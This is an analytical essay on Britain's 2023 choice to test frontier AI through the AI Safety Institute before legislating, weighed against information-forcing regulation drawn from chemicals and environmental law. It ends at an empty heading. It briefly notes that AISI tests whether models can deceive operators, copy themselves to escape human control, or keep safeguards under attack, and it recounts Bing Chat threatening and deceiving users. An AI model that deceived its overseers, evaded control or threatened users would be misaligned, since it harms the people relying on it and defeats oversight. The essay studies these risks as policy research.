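# Information-forcing regulation and the British case for studying frontier AI before legislating

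## The British case for studying frontier AI before legislating

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in Britain decided to study the most capable AI systems before writing laws for them. It set up a public body to test those systems and asked the companies that build them to cooperate. Critics answered that a government cannot learn what it needs to know through voluntary cooperation. They argued for the early introduction of information-forcing regulation, which obliges companies to disclose what they know, report what goes wrong and let outsiders examine their models. The two sides largely agree that understanding the systems matters, but disagree about whether the state can gain that understanding without compulsion.

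For its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, as quoted by the think tank Demos and the research centre GovAI (2024). "General-purpose" excludes systems such as AlphaFold, which only predicts the structure of proteins. The definition is awkward to write into a statute because a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later.

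Few companies (called developers here) train these models, mainly because of the cost. A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for it, told MPs that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. He expected developers to spend between 10 and 100 times as much on the models due in 2024 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

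### What developers know and governments do not

Economists call it an information asymmetry when a regulated firm knows more about a risk than the government does. GPT-4 is a clear example. OpenAI finished the model in the summer of 2022 and then, by Clifford's account, spent six months finding out what it could do and whether it was dangerous, largely with its own staff and a few outside contractors. During those months, a minister who wanted the same information could have got it only from the company.

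The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the leading companies, and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. The department blamed the "insight gaps" between industry, government and the public on technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns. It added that even developers who wanted to tell the government what they knew had no clear channel for doing so.

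Governments also have some information that developers lack. Clifford told the committee that private companies cannot adequately test for the most extreme biological, chemical and cyber threats because they don't have governments' secret knowledge about them. Developers can predict that a more expensive model will be more capable, but Clifford told the MPs that neither they nor the government can say beforehand what it will be able to do in a particular field. Even full access to a developer's files would therefore leave a government without some of the information it needs, because no one would yet have run the tests that produce it.

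### The Taskforce and the institute

The body that Britain built to close this gap originally had a different job, a large part of which was to promote economic growth. In March 2023 the government published a white paper on AI regulation that called specific action on foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other firms build products) "premature", since it might stifle innovation and hold back adoption. The government then announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes the taskforce's original aims as sovereign capability and the broad adoption of safe and reliable models.

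Safety became central over the following months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak and discussed the risk that AI could threaten human survival. In June Ian Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair. He was a technology entrepreneur who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. By September the Taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and, as Markson notes in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*, had published its first progress report.

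On 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit, the government made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both names are abbreviated as AISI. The department gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". According to the UK government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first task was to set up testing processes before the next generation of models arrived in 2024.

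The department said AISI should find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, and whether it manipulates people or treats them unfairly. AISI was also to test whether a model's safeguards hold against a determined attacker, and whether the model has abilities that might let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Another of its tasks was to work on the science of AI testing, which was still young. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared beside Clifford, told the committee that there was still a lot to learn about evaluation, and that this was a reason to fund it publicly. The department warned that evaluators can underestimate what a system can do.

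The institute has since grown. According to a 2026 New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, far more than its American counterpart receives.

### Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023

Sunak explained the reasoning behind this at the Royal Society in London, a week before the summit. The published text, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), begins with the dangers: chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and, in the most unlikely but extreme case, a complete loss of human control. Sunak told the public not to lose sleep over that last possibility, but he thought its consequences were serious enough that a responsible leader had to act.

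He then said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. Even they did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of, and they had an incentive to build the best models fastest, so he argued that the country "should not rely on them marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

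Sunak said the British answer was "not to rush to regulate", and he gave two reasons.

He called the first a point of principle, saying that Britain believes in innovation and so the government would always have a presumption in favour of encouraging it. For the second, he asked how, "in any case", a government can "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

These two reasons are independent of each other. The presumption in favour of innovation would hold even if ministers understood frontier AI perfectly. It can be outweighed, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the law. The argument from ignorance supports delay only until the government understands the technology. A critic who shows that some law would *produce* understanding has therefore answered the second reason but not the first. He still has to say what burden the law would place on firms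 and why the knowledge justifies it.

How much regulation would harm innovation depends on which companies it covers. Clifford was worried about small ones. He told the committee that a potential criticism of the EU's AI Act, then in draft, and of President Biden's executive order on AI was that they tried to anticipate everything that might go wrong, even in a two-person business. He did not have the same worry about the largest companies, saying that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". On that view, the innovation argument is much weaker against duties confined to a handful of frontier developers than against a general AI law.

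Sunak proposed building expertise inside government instead of legislating. He pointed to the £100 million already invested and announced the new institute, which he said would examine and test new types of AI so that the country understood what each model could do. He acknowledged that this required the companies' collaboration, but he thought Britain had an advantage because they had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Much of the plan depended on that access, because without it the companies would be left to assess their own models.

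### The argument in premises

Sunak did not lay out a formal argument, but his speech, the founding paper and the evidence of the two witnesses fit together into one:

1. Good law for a technology requires an understanding of what the technology can do and how it might cause harm.
2. The British state does not yet have that understanding of frontier AI.
3. A public body with its own experts can gain it by testing models.
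4. Developers will voluntarily give that body enough access for it to do the work.
5. So the state should build the testing body first and legislate later.

The case for the first premise is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If Parliament had legislated in the autumn of 2023, it would have had to decide which models to cover, which dangers to guard against and which tests a model must pass, for systems that did not yet exist and whose abilities their developers could not forecast. A bad guess could burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones. It could also give false comfort, since a firm that had passed the wrong test could say it had complied with the law.

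The government conceded the second premise. The department wrote that states could develop effective policy and regulation only if they understood the technology better "than they do today".

There was some early evidence for the third. Mian told the committee that recruitment from universities and companies had gone better than he had feared, and that the Taskforce had presented findings at every summit roundtable. He cautioned that a lot of the work had not been peer reviewed, and he would not call the institute fully operational. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later praised it for moving as quickly as a technology start-up, in remarks that Ritchie and colleagues quote. AISI tests Anthropic, among other companies, so Clark was well placed to judge its speed, but he is not a neutral witness on whether it sees enough.

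The case for information-forcing regulation is an argument against the fourth premise. The conclusion can fail even if the other three are true, because a testing body that does not get the models, or gets them too late or in too limited a form, will not gain the understanding that the later law is supposed to be based on. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged this when it wrote that the institute's research and evaluations "will depend on access to frontier AI systems".

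Ministers had reasons to expect developers to grant access. Three leading developers had agreed to it over the summer. At the summit, nine companies agreed to work with the governments of the G7 and a few like-minded partners on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford thought the companies also had some commercial interest in cooperating, since they sell largely to other businesses and people adopt AI that they believe is safe. The institute could also offer developers tests informed by the state's knowledge of weapons and cyber threats, which they could not easily buy elsewhere. Under an agreement, testing could also start at once. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pointed out that the previous day's King's Speech had set the last legislative programme before an election, so a bill left out of it would have to wait until 2025.

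Delaying legislation is safe only if nothing terrible happens first. The plan relied on Clifford's judgement that the models of 2023 posed relatively low risk, but he also told the committee that far more powerful systems were months away.

The conclusion is also imprecise, because "legislation" can mean rules about what a developer may build or release, or a duty to tell the government what the developer has built. Ignorance of the technology is a good reason to delay such rules, but much less obviously a reason to delay a reporting duty.

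### A promise and a power

In this debate, a voluntary agreement is a developer's promise, not enforceable by law, to share information or access. A statutory power is one that Parliament gives to a named body. The statute sets out what the body may ask for, and a developer that refuses faces a penalty or a court order. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer negotiates the terms and may later change its mind, for example because it has new managers or a rival is about to release a better model. The government can then object but cannot force the developer to comply.

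When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford about access to models, he said that the summit agreement was "not a law" and that the companies could, in theory, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. The detailed access agreements with the first three developers were still under negotiation, and he called them hugely complex because they involved commercial secrets, intellectual property and security concerns.

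He also explained that the government wanted testers to have at least the form of access the public would get, and was not asking for the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the model itself). AISI should be able to test a model through a chatbot if that was how the public would use it, and should test the whole model if the developer meant to publish it. One term went beyond ordinary use. The developers agreed not to use the testers' questions in any future version of a model, so that the government's knowledge of threats would not leak into the product.

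AISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model or a document, or stop a release. Ministers created it by announcement, in a paper presented to Parliament, where the department stated that it "is not a regulator" and would share information "on a voluntary basis". The department also ruled out any responsibility for release decisions and any role in certifying a system as safe. AISI can do roughly what any invited expert can do, but with a large budget and the help of the security services. It can test models that developers give it and, like anyone else, can test openly published models without asking. It can publish its results and pass them to ministers, to other countries and to regulators that do have powers. Developers often act on its findings. Xander Davies, who leads its simulated attacks on AI systems, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team reports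 and then come back to it.

Other British regulators do have statutory powers, and the government relied on them for the *uses* of AI. The Information Commissioner, for instance, can enforce data protection law against a company that trains or deploys a model. Mian defended the absence of an AI bill by saying that the government had seen no evidence that such regulators lacked the powers they needed. Clark replied that it would be a remarkable coincidence if none of them needed any change. However, Mian did not claim that existing powers were enough for frontier models. He told the committee that "the gap has been on the safety side", and that the government was filling it by investing in the capability to test.

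In July 2026 the government moved AISI from the science department to the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). It still relied on requests to developers that November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and was "offering the expertise" of the institute to evaluate their models (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

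## What information-forcing regulation is

Information-forcing regulation is law whose main purpose is to make those who hold information about a risk disclose it, or to make those who could produce such information do so. It can impose a disclosure duty, which requires a developer to give a public body its safety test results, or a testing duty, which requires a developer to run specified tests. Neither duty limits what the developer may build or sell. Rules that do are substantive rules, and Sunak's argument from ignorance is strongest against them.

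Most of the experience with information duties comes from chemicals and pollution, and most of the theory comes from contract law and environmental law.

### Information duties and other kinds of law

The legal scholar Karkkainen (2008) paraphrased America's environmental statutes as commandments, such as "Thou shalt not cause harm to any fish or wildlife species" on the endangered list. Administrative, civil and criminal penalties back these substantive rules. Similar penalties can back information duties, so they are not necessarily gentler. The difference is that a firm can comply fully with an information duty and still sell a dangerous product. The outcome then depends on how regulators, courts and customers respond to the information.

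Information-forcing rules are harder to distinguish from substantive ones when a law makes data a condition of sale, because a firm without the data cannot sell its product. Such a law is still information-forcing if the firm can sell once it hands over the data. If a regulator can refuse permission after reviewing the data because the product is too dangerous, the law also contains a substantive rule.

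Voluntary transparency can give officials the same document that information-forcing regulation would. The two differ only when a firm would rather not send the document or wants to choose which parts to send.

Consumer labels are written for shoppers, who have only a few seconds to read them and can't test the product themselves. A label therefore reduces what the manufacturer knows to a short warning, whereas a regulator wants the study behind it. Labels can still change products. *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) cites research that found manufacturers took lead out of taps, ceramics and the foil caps of wine bottles to avoid printing the warnings that California requires.

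An information duty applies to every firm in a class before anyone suspects a breach, whereas an investigation usually starts with a suspicion about a particular firm. One statute can provide for both. The Toxic Substances Control Act, in the U.S. Code (2020), has separate sections for testing, for reporting, and for inspections and subpoenas. A subpoena does little to reveal a risk that nobody has studied, because there are no records to obtain.

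### Making firms reveal and making firms find out

Information-forcing rules can make a firm reveal what it already knows, and they can also make it find out what it does not know. Karkkainen thinks the second use is especially useful when the firm lacks the information but is best placed to produce it, which he says is common in environmental regulation.

A law can require companies to disclose what they know without requiring them to find out more. The Toxic Substances Control Act generally requires an American company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts to make a new chemical. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the company must include any test data it has and describe any other data it could reasonably obtain. It did not have to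 test the chemical first, and EPA officials told the auditors that companies typically didn't. A company could therefore comply with the disclosure duty while telling the agency almost nothing about toxicity.

Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that firms have good reasons to leave such gaps open. A firm that studies the harm its product might do pays for the study and, if the results are bad, can expect fines and tighter restrictions. In her view, environmental law mostly fails to counteract this incentive and often strengthens it, by leaving the agency to gather the evidence it needs before it can act. She adds that when the stakes are high, firms also spend money to discredit public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

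If she is right, a duty to disclose only what one knows gives a firm one more reason to avoid finding out. Her remedies therefore include standard information requirements, incentives to produce information, and penalties for concealing it. She also recommends subsidies for government research, which is close to what Britain did when it set up AISI.

Her account fits AI developers only in part. OpenAI spent six months studying GPT-4 before release, though no law required it, and a developer has to test a model's abilities to know what it is selling. The incentive to stay ignorant is probably stronger for tests that can only reveal problems, such as a search for ways a model might help someone make a weapon.

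### Penalty defaults

The legal idea behind the term "information-forcing" comes from a 1989 article on contracts by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. Much of contract law consists of default rules, which apply when the parties have not agreed anything on a point. Ayres and Gertner noticed that some default rules are deliberately unattractive to one side, rather than what most parties would have chosen. They called these *penalty defaults* and argued that they give the better-informed party a reason to disclose what it knows.

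Their main example, which Karkkainen retells, is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill needed a replacement crankshaft to run, and the carrier delivered it late. The miller sued for the profits he had lost. The court held that he could not recover them unless the carrier had known of the special circumstances that made delay costly.

The miller knows how much a delay would cost him, but the carrier does not. If the law made carriers pay for every loss, a miller with an unusual amount at stake could say nothing, pay the ordinary price and leave the carrier with the risk. Under the *Hadley* rule, he loses his claim if he stays silent, so he has to disclose the risk or negotiate a special term. If he negotiates, the carrier will almost certainly ask how large the loss could be.

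A penalty default forces out information only if silence would leave the informed party worse off than disclosure. A miller who reveals that he has a lot to lose can expect to pay a higher price, so he may prefer to keep quiet and carry the risk himself.

Karkkainen applied the idea to regulation. A regulatory penalty default is a harsh rule that a firm can escape by offering the regulator an acceptable alternative. To get the alternative approved, the firm has to reveal what it knows and sometimes do new research. His leading example is California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to give a "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone they expose to listed chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The penalty for failing to warn is up to $2,500 a day for each violation. A business does not have to warn if it can show that the exposure poses no significant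 risk, which for a carcinogen generally means no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

A factory that emits such a chemical may not know whom its smoke reaches. The law does not define exactly what an adequate warning is, and a jury may decide afterwards whether the factory gave one. If the factory claims that the risk is insignificant, it has to prove it. However, a state agency can set a numerical exposure limit for a chemical, and a firm that stays below the limit is safe from these lawsuits. Firms in California therefore want the regulator to set limits, and have a reason to supply the toxicity data it needs. Karkkainen reports that the state had set nearly 300 limits, far faster than regulators usually manage.

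A direct duty to disclose requires the regulator to know what to ask for. Under a penalty default, the firm has to work out what would satisfy the regulator, which is an advantage when the government knows little. An AI law with a penalty default might make a developer liable for certain harms unless it had first submitted its model for outside testing.

The disadvantage is that the default has to be harsh to work, which a government worried about burdening innovation will not like. Karkkainen concedes that the risk assessments needed to escape Proposition 65 are often more than an ordinary factory can manage. He also cites critics of negotiated regulation, who fear that powerful firms will dominate the bargaining.

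### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. Its statement of policy, still in the U.S. Code, makes the development of information about chemicals "the responsibility of those who manufacture and those who process" them, but the act's section on testing fell short of that policy.

Before EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it had to find that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and either substantial amounts were reaching the environment or there was significant human exposure. In both cases, the agency also had to show that existing data were insufficient to predict the chemical's effects and that testing was necessary. It then had to issue a formal rule setting out these findings, with enough evidence to survive a challenge in court.

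So if EPA relied on risk, it needed some evidence of danger before it could order tests for that danger. "May present" demanded less than proof, and the finding about quantities required no evidence of toxicity. But for that finding the agency still had to gather evidence about production and exposure and follow the same slow procedure. GAO's 2013 audit, *Chemical Regulation*, found that a testing rule could take three to five years to finalise and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to do the tests. The agency could therefore wait five to seven and a half years for an answer.

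The law produced little test data. In 1991, GAO's *Toxic Substances* reported that test results had been obtained for only 22 chemicals since the law was passed. By 2005, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. In *Chemical Regulation*, GAO testimony to a Senate committee, Stephenson (2006) blamed the law for putting the cost and delay of obtaining data on EPA instead of the companies.

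EPA had other sources of information. For new chemicals it used models that predict toxicity from the known effects of similar molecules. EPA considered the models reasonable screening tools that raised false alarms more often than they missed dangers, though GAO found that they were not always accurate. In 1998 EPA started a voluntary programme for chemicals that companies made or imported at a rate of at least a million pounds a year. Companies began to provide basic test data on about 2,800 of them, at least fourteen times as many as EPA had ever ordered tests for.

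That comparison is good evidence for the British government's position, since it shows that a voluntary programme can do better than a badly designed legal power. But the industry did not agree to provide tests for 300 of the chemicals on the programme's original list, and the auditors were unsure whether the data would be enough to determine the risks of the rest.

Information also did not lead automatically to action. According to the 1991 audit, EPA had concluded that three of the tested chemicals were dangerous, but it did not regulate them because it believed the risks were not significant or unreasonable. This supports the claim that an information duty is separate from a substantive rule, and it shows that an information duty does not always lead to one.

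Congress changed the law in June 2016. Under the amended section of the U.S. Code, EPA may require new information that it needs to review a new chemical or evaluate the risk of an existing one. In those cases, it no longer has to find risk or exposure first, and it can issue an order directly to companies instead of writing a rule. It must still explain why it needs the information, how it used what was already available, and why it chose an order. It must generally require simple screening tests before more advanced ones.

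EPA may also require data so that it can decide which chemicals to examine first, but Congress barred it from using that power to set a minimum data requirement for chemicals in general.

In March 2022 EPA used the new power to order seven companies to test 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a solvent used in making plastics. The agency wanted a study of how the solvent affects reproduction in birds, according to E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders*. The companies' trade association challenged the order, and in July 2024 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2024), ruled in its favour, holding unanimously that EPA had not given substantial evidence that the tests were necessary. The three judges refused to count the part of the agency's record that it had not made public. Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024) noted that this was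 the first judicial opinion on the power.

The ruling protects companies from paying for tests that an agency cannot justify. It also means the reform lowered the burden on the regulator without removing it. More than two years after the order, the agency had to explain itself again.

### REACH

The European Union puts the burden of providing data on companies from the start. Article 5 of REACH, its 2006 chemicals regulation, is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must generally register the substance before making or selling it in the EU. To register, the company must submit information about the substance's properties and hazards, with more required at higher tonnages.

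Under REACH, companies are responsible for supplying missing data, and the authorities can ask about a substance without first showing that it may be dangerous. By contrast, a chemical could stay on sale under the American law of 1976 because nobody knew anything about it.

This has drawbacks. Companies must pay for information about many substances that turn out to be harmless, and some tests use animals. Legislators must also decide in advance what counts as adequate data. REACH's legislators could do that because toxicologists already had standard tests for properties such as acute toxicity and the tendency to cause mutations. REACH also has substantive rules, with separate procedures for restricting dangerous substances, so its overall record is not a clean test of information duties.

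### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory, which the United States introduced in 1988, requires much less. Industrial facilities above certain thresholds must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The inventory sets no limit on releases, so a factory that doubles its emissions from one year to the next still complies if it reports them.

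Pollution fell anyway. David Roe, a co-author of Proposition 65, calculated that air emissions of carcinogens fell by 50 percent nationwide between 1988 and 1997, and by 85 percent in California. Cohen (2001) describes considerable interest after 1988 in using disclosure to complement or replace ordinary regulation. According to the law review article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, many people called this approach the third wave of environmental law because the inventory "seemed to decrease" pollution through disclosure alone.

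It is hard to say how much of the national fall the inventory caused. Companies in those years also faced conventional emission standards, regulated themselves to some extent and responded to changing ideas about how a firm should treat the environment. Karkkainen lists these, along with the inventory, as confounding factors in the dispute over how much credit Proposition 65 deserves for California's larger fall. The inventory applied in every state, so it cannot by itself explain why California did so much better. Roe credits Proposition 65 with the difference, but he helped to write it.

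Companies write the reports themselves and may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a change in how they estimate can look like a fall in pollution.

The inventory is still a useful example for a government that does not understand a technology well. Legislators could require factories to report emissions without knowing what level was safe. But the reports mainly give quantities. They do not show who breathed a chemical or whether it made anyone ill, and a legislator who wanted to set a safe limit would still need toxicity studies.

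### How AI models differ from chemicals

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies the distinction between information duties and substantive rules to AI. Some features of the chemical laws don't work well for AI.

A chemical is the same substance whoever makes it and whenever they sell it. The American law relies on this when it lets a company ask for an exemption from testing, and share the cost, if another company has already tested an equivalent chemical. Two developers' models are never equivalent in this sense, and a developer can alter its own model after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. A test result for an AI model therefore goes out of date, unlike a measurement of a chemical's boiling point. Even for chemicals, information about exposure can become outdated. GAO found that production and uses could change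 substantially after EPA's review, and that companies usually did not have to update their estimates.

Test methods are a bigger difficulty. An American testing order must specify the protocol the company must follow, and the U.S. Code mentions established kinds of study, such as tests on whole animals and epidemiological research. A list of compulsory AI tests written in 2023, when the science of testing models was still young, might have forced developers to produce a lot of useless information. This is a reason for caution about testing duties in particular, because a duty to hand over the results of tests a developer has already run does not depend on the legislator's choice of test.

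The American procedure would also be much too slow for AI. A chemical testing rule could take five to seven and a half years, and by then a frontier model would be far behind newer ones.

In other respects AI is the easier case. EPA faced tens of thousands of chemicals, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could deal with each company individually. Those companies also already do some of the testing.

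The American court refused to consider evidence outside the public record, and excluding such evidence would be a more serious problem for AI than for solvents. A British law might let a regulator order a test based on the government's secret knowledge of weapons and cyber threats. If the law also let the developer challenge the order, Parliament would have to decide how a court could review the reasons without publishing them.

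## Why waiting may not bring understanding

Critics of the British plan accept that ministers understood too little about frontier AI in 2023 to write good substantive rules for it. But they think a government that waits until it understands the technology may wait for a long time, because the companies that have the information have no duty to give it up. Their reply has five premises:

1. Developers hold the facts that matter most for regulating frontier AI, or nobody can produce those facts without their help.
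2. Developers have reasons to withhold some of them.
3. Voluntary sharing therefore leaves gaps, and the gaps are not random.
4. Legal duties would narrow the gaps.
5. A government needs less understanding to impose such duties than to write substantive rules.

If all five premises are true, a government's ignorance is a reason to create information duties early. The premises do not support an early law on what developers may build. They also do not show that the knowledge is worth the burden of the duties, so Sunak's presumption in favour of innovation still needs an answer.

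### Who holds the facts

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked a group of academics how the state should govern the technology. In their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that frontier laboratories have "the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks.

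They also thought that developers could not fully understand those risks alone. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for dangers in a model, far more than any developer employs to do this, and they have more varied backgrounds and no commercial tie to the company. Nobody will know some of what a government wants to learn until someone with access to the model looks for it.

Other companies hold some of the facts. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people do with their copies. Bommasani and colleagues suggest turning to the firms that host models, which can count downloads and queries. A disclosure duty that covered only developers would leave out this information.

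AISI can test published models without asking anyone, which also weakens the first premise. It still can't see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's own tests found. The premise is strongest for models that a company runs only on its own servers, especially those it has not yet released.

### Why a developer might keep quiet

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web. Users found that it sometimes became angry or deceptive, and it threatened some of them. Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of what they call selective disclosure. Microsoft fixed the faults, but they say it never published a report on the technical and managerial choices that had led to the behaviour. Such a report would have been useful to other researchers, but it would not have helped Microsoft's public relations.

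Microsoft did not volunteer an embarrassing account to the public in this episode, but it might have given one to a government that asked in private.

Companies also have legal reasons to stay silent about dangers. Casper and colleagues quote advice from a legal website warning that an engineer who emails his supervisor about a design fault may give the other side evidence in a later lawsuit. They argue that companies in safety-critical fields will tend not to write dangers down unless the law requires it.

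Companies have publicly cast doubt on dangers that their own research showed. Bommasani and colleagues describe how American cigarette manufacturers in 1954 paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harms of smoking, while privately funding research that confirmed those harms. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

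Some people who commented on a draft of the California report thought this comparison with tobacco companies was unfair to AI companies, which publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and in some cases release the weights. Bommasani and colleagues had written that they did not mean to attribute tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. They thought it was too early to know whether the developers would live up to their public declarations.

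The second premise does not depend on the comparison. An honest developer may withhold a test result because rivals would learn from it, attackers could use it, or the model is due out next week and the result is ambiguous. Some of these are good reasons not to publish the result, but weaker reasons not to share it with a government that can keep it confidential.

### Why it matters which facts are missing

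Suppose a developer has run ten safety tests on a model, and two gave alarming results. If it sends the government five results chosen at random, the government will on average see one of the alarming ones. If the developer chooses the five, it can leave out both, and the government may end up more confident in the model than if it had received nothing.

A sensible official would allow for this. If she knows the company ran ten tests, she can ask for the other five and treat a refusal as a bad sign. But she can't ask about tests she has never heard of, so even a duty just to list the tests would help her.

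The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, provides some evidence of which facts are missing. It scored 14 large developers on how much they disclosed to the public. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks, 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for measures to reduce risks and 15 percent for the model's effects after release.

Disclosure was uneven, but of these four topics, developers scored best on risks, which one would not expect if they mainly hid bad news. They scored worst on effects after release, which developers of open models often cannot measure. The index also covers only public disclosure, and a company may tell officials things it does not publish.

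*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses volunteered less evidence than others, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law.

The researchers were testing for "information capture", Wagner's term for the advantage that well-resourced firms gain by submitting large volumes of technical material. They found little support for the idea that comments alone give firms this advantage. More relevant to the critics' argument, businesses supplied relatively little evidence through this open, voluntary channel. However, Tran and colleagues covered businesses of all kinds and counted only citations, which would not reveal unpublished test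 results. Their study therefore cannot show whether frontier developers were withholding such results.

This evidence supports the claim that voluntary sharing leaves uneven gaps. The stronger claim, that developers systematically leave out what would count against them, is inferred more from their incentives than from direct observation. Direct observation is difficult because outsiders seldom learn what a company left out.

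### What a legal duty would add

If developers have a legal duty to disclose information, they can be punished for withholding it. If the law also punishes misleading omissions, a developer with more than five results can no longer lawfully send five and let officials assume there were no others.

Information-forcing regulation may still fail in practice. For decades, American law obtained very little test data on chemicals. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI law in New York that let each company decide whether the law applied to it. Many companies disclosed nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether they had broken the law, a situation known as "null compliance".

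A weak information duty can also block a stronger one, so it is not always a harmless first step. The first American cigarette warning, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Manufacturers had lobbied for it instead of a tougher warning, and weak federal rules then overrode the states that wanted to do more.

Compulsion may also make companies less open with officials. A developer that used to discuss its worries freely with AISI's researchers might start to answer through its lawyers and send only what the statute requires, so the government would lose some of those discussions even as it gained some documents.

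Even full compliance would leave some problems. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers tend to study what they can easily measure, and that there is no data on unprecedented disasters before they happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke apart during its tenth launch in 1986. Companies also do much of the research themselves. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI. Even if a government received every document these companies had, the documents would cover only the questions the companies had chosen to study.

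### The economics of waiting

The classic economic analysis of when to wait for information is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government must decide whether to develop a stretch of wild land and does not know how much people will later value it in its natural state. The government can still develop the land later if it preserves it now, but it cannot restore the land once it is developed. When the government expects to learn more in the meantime, preservation therefore has an extra benefit, which it would overlook if it simply compared the expected gains and losses of the two uses.

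Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, and economists now call this benefit *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Sunak's second reason resembles this theory if the irreversible commitment is a statute. Parliament can repeal a statute, although companies will not recover what they spent on complying with it. Releasing a model's weights is harder to reverse, because nobody can recall them once they are on thousands of computers. If the release is the irreversible commitment, the theory favours holding the model back until someone has studied it, which Sunak did not propose.

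The theory also assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher considered this case, which they call "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable if the government is waiting for, say, a census of rare birds, but less reasonable if the question is whether there is oil under the land, because somebody has to drill to find out.

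*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes the same distinction for technology, separating learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by using more of it. Waiting postpones the benefits, but learning by doing can irreversibly expand a dangerous technology. Earlier models of technology regulation mostly assumed only one kind of learning. With frontier AI, both happen at once, but the developer does most of the learning by doing and sees the results first.

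The critics argue that what a government learns while it waits also depends on the law. Leaving the law alone loses nothing if understanding comes with time, but if it comes largely from documents and models that developers may refuse to share, a government without the legal power to obtain them could end the delay knowing little more than it did at the start.

The government did try to learn faster while it waited, by funding an institute. The disagreement is over whether that funding needed a legal power to go with it.

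*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a similar choice for a company deciding whether to adopt AI. The company can deploy the technology now, wait, or pay a limited sum for a pilot. A pilot teaches the company things about its own organisation that it would not learn by waiting, and the company can still decide against full deployment. An information duty likewise costs something now but leaves the decision on substantive rules for later.

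The same paper cites a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that delay preserves an option only if the decision-maker will have a real decision to make later and has a limited amount to lose in the meantime. A government that postpones a bill each year without saying what would change its mind fails the first condition.

Delay can also make the later decision harder to carry out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose early designers expected a small community of trusted users. In the 1970s, researchers were writing about the need for better security. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines in a day. By the time the network was commercial, the weaknesses were very hard to remove. But a poorly designed law also becomes hard to change once companies have adapted to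 it.

### A worked example

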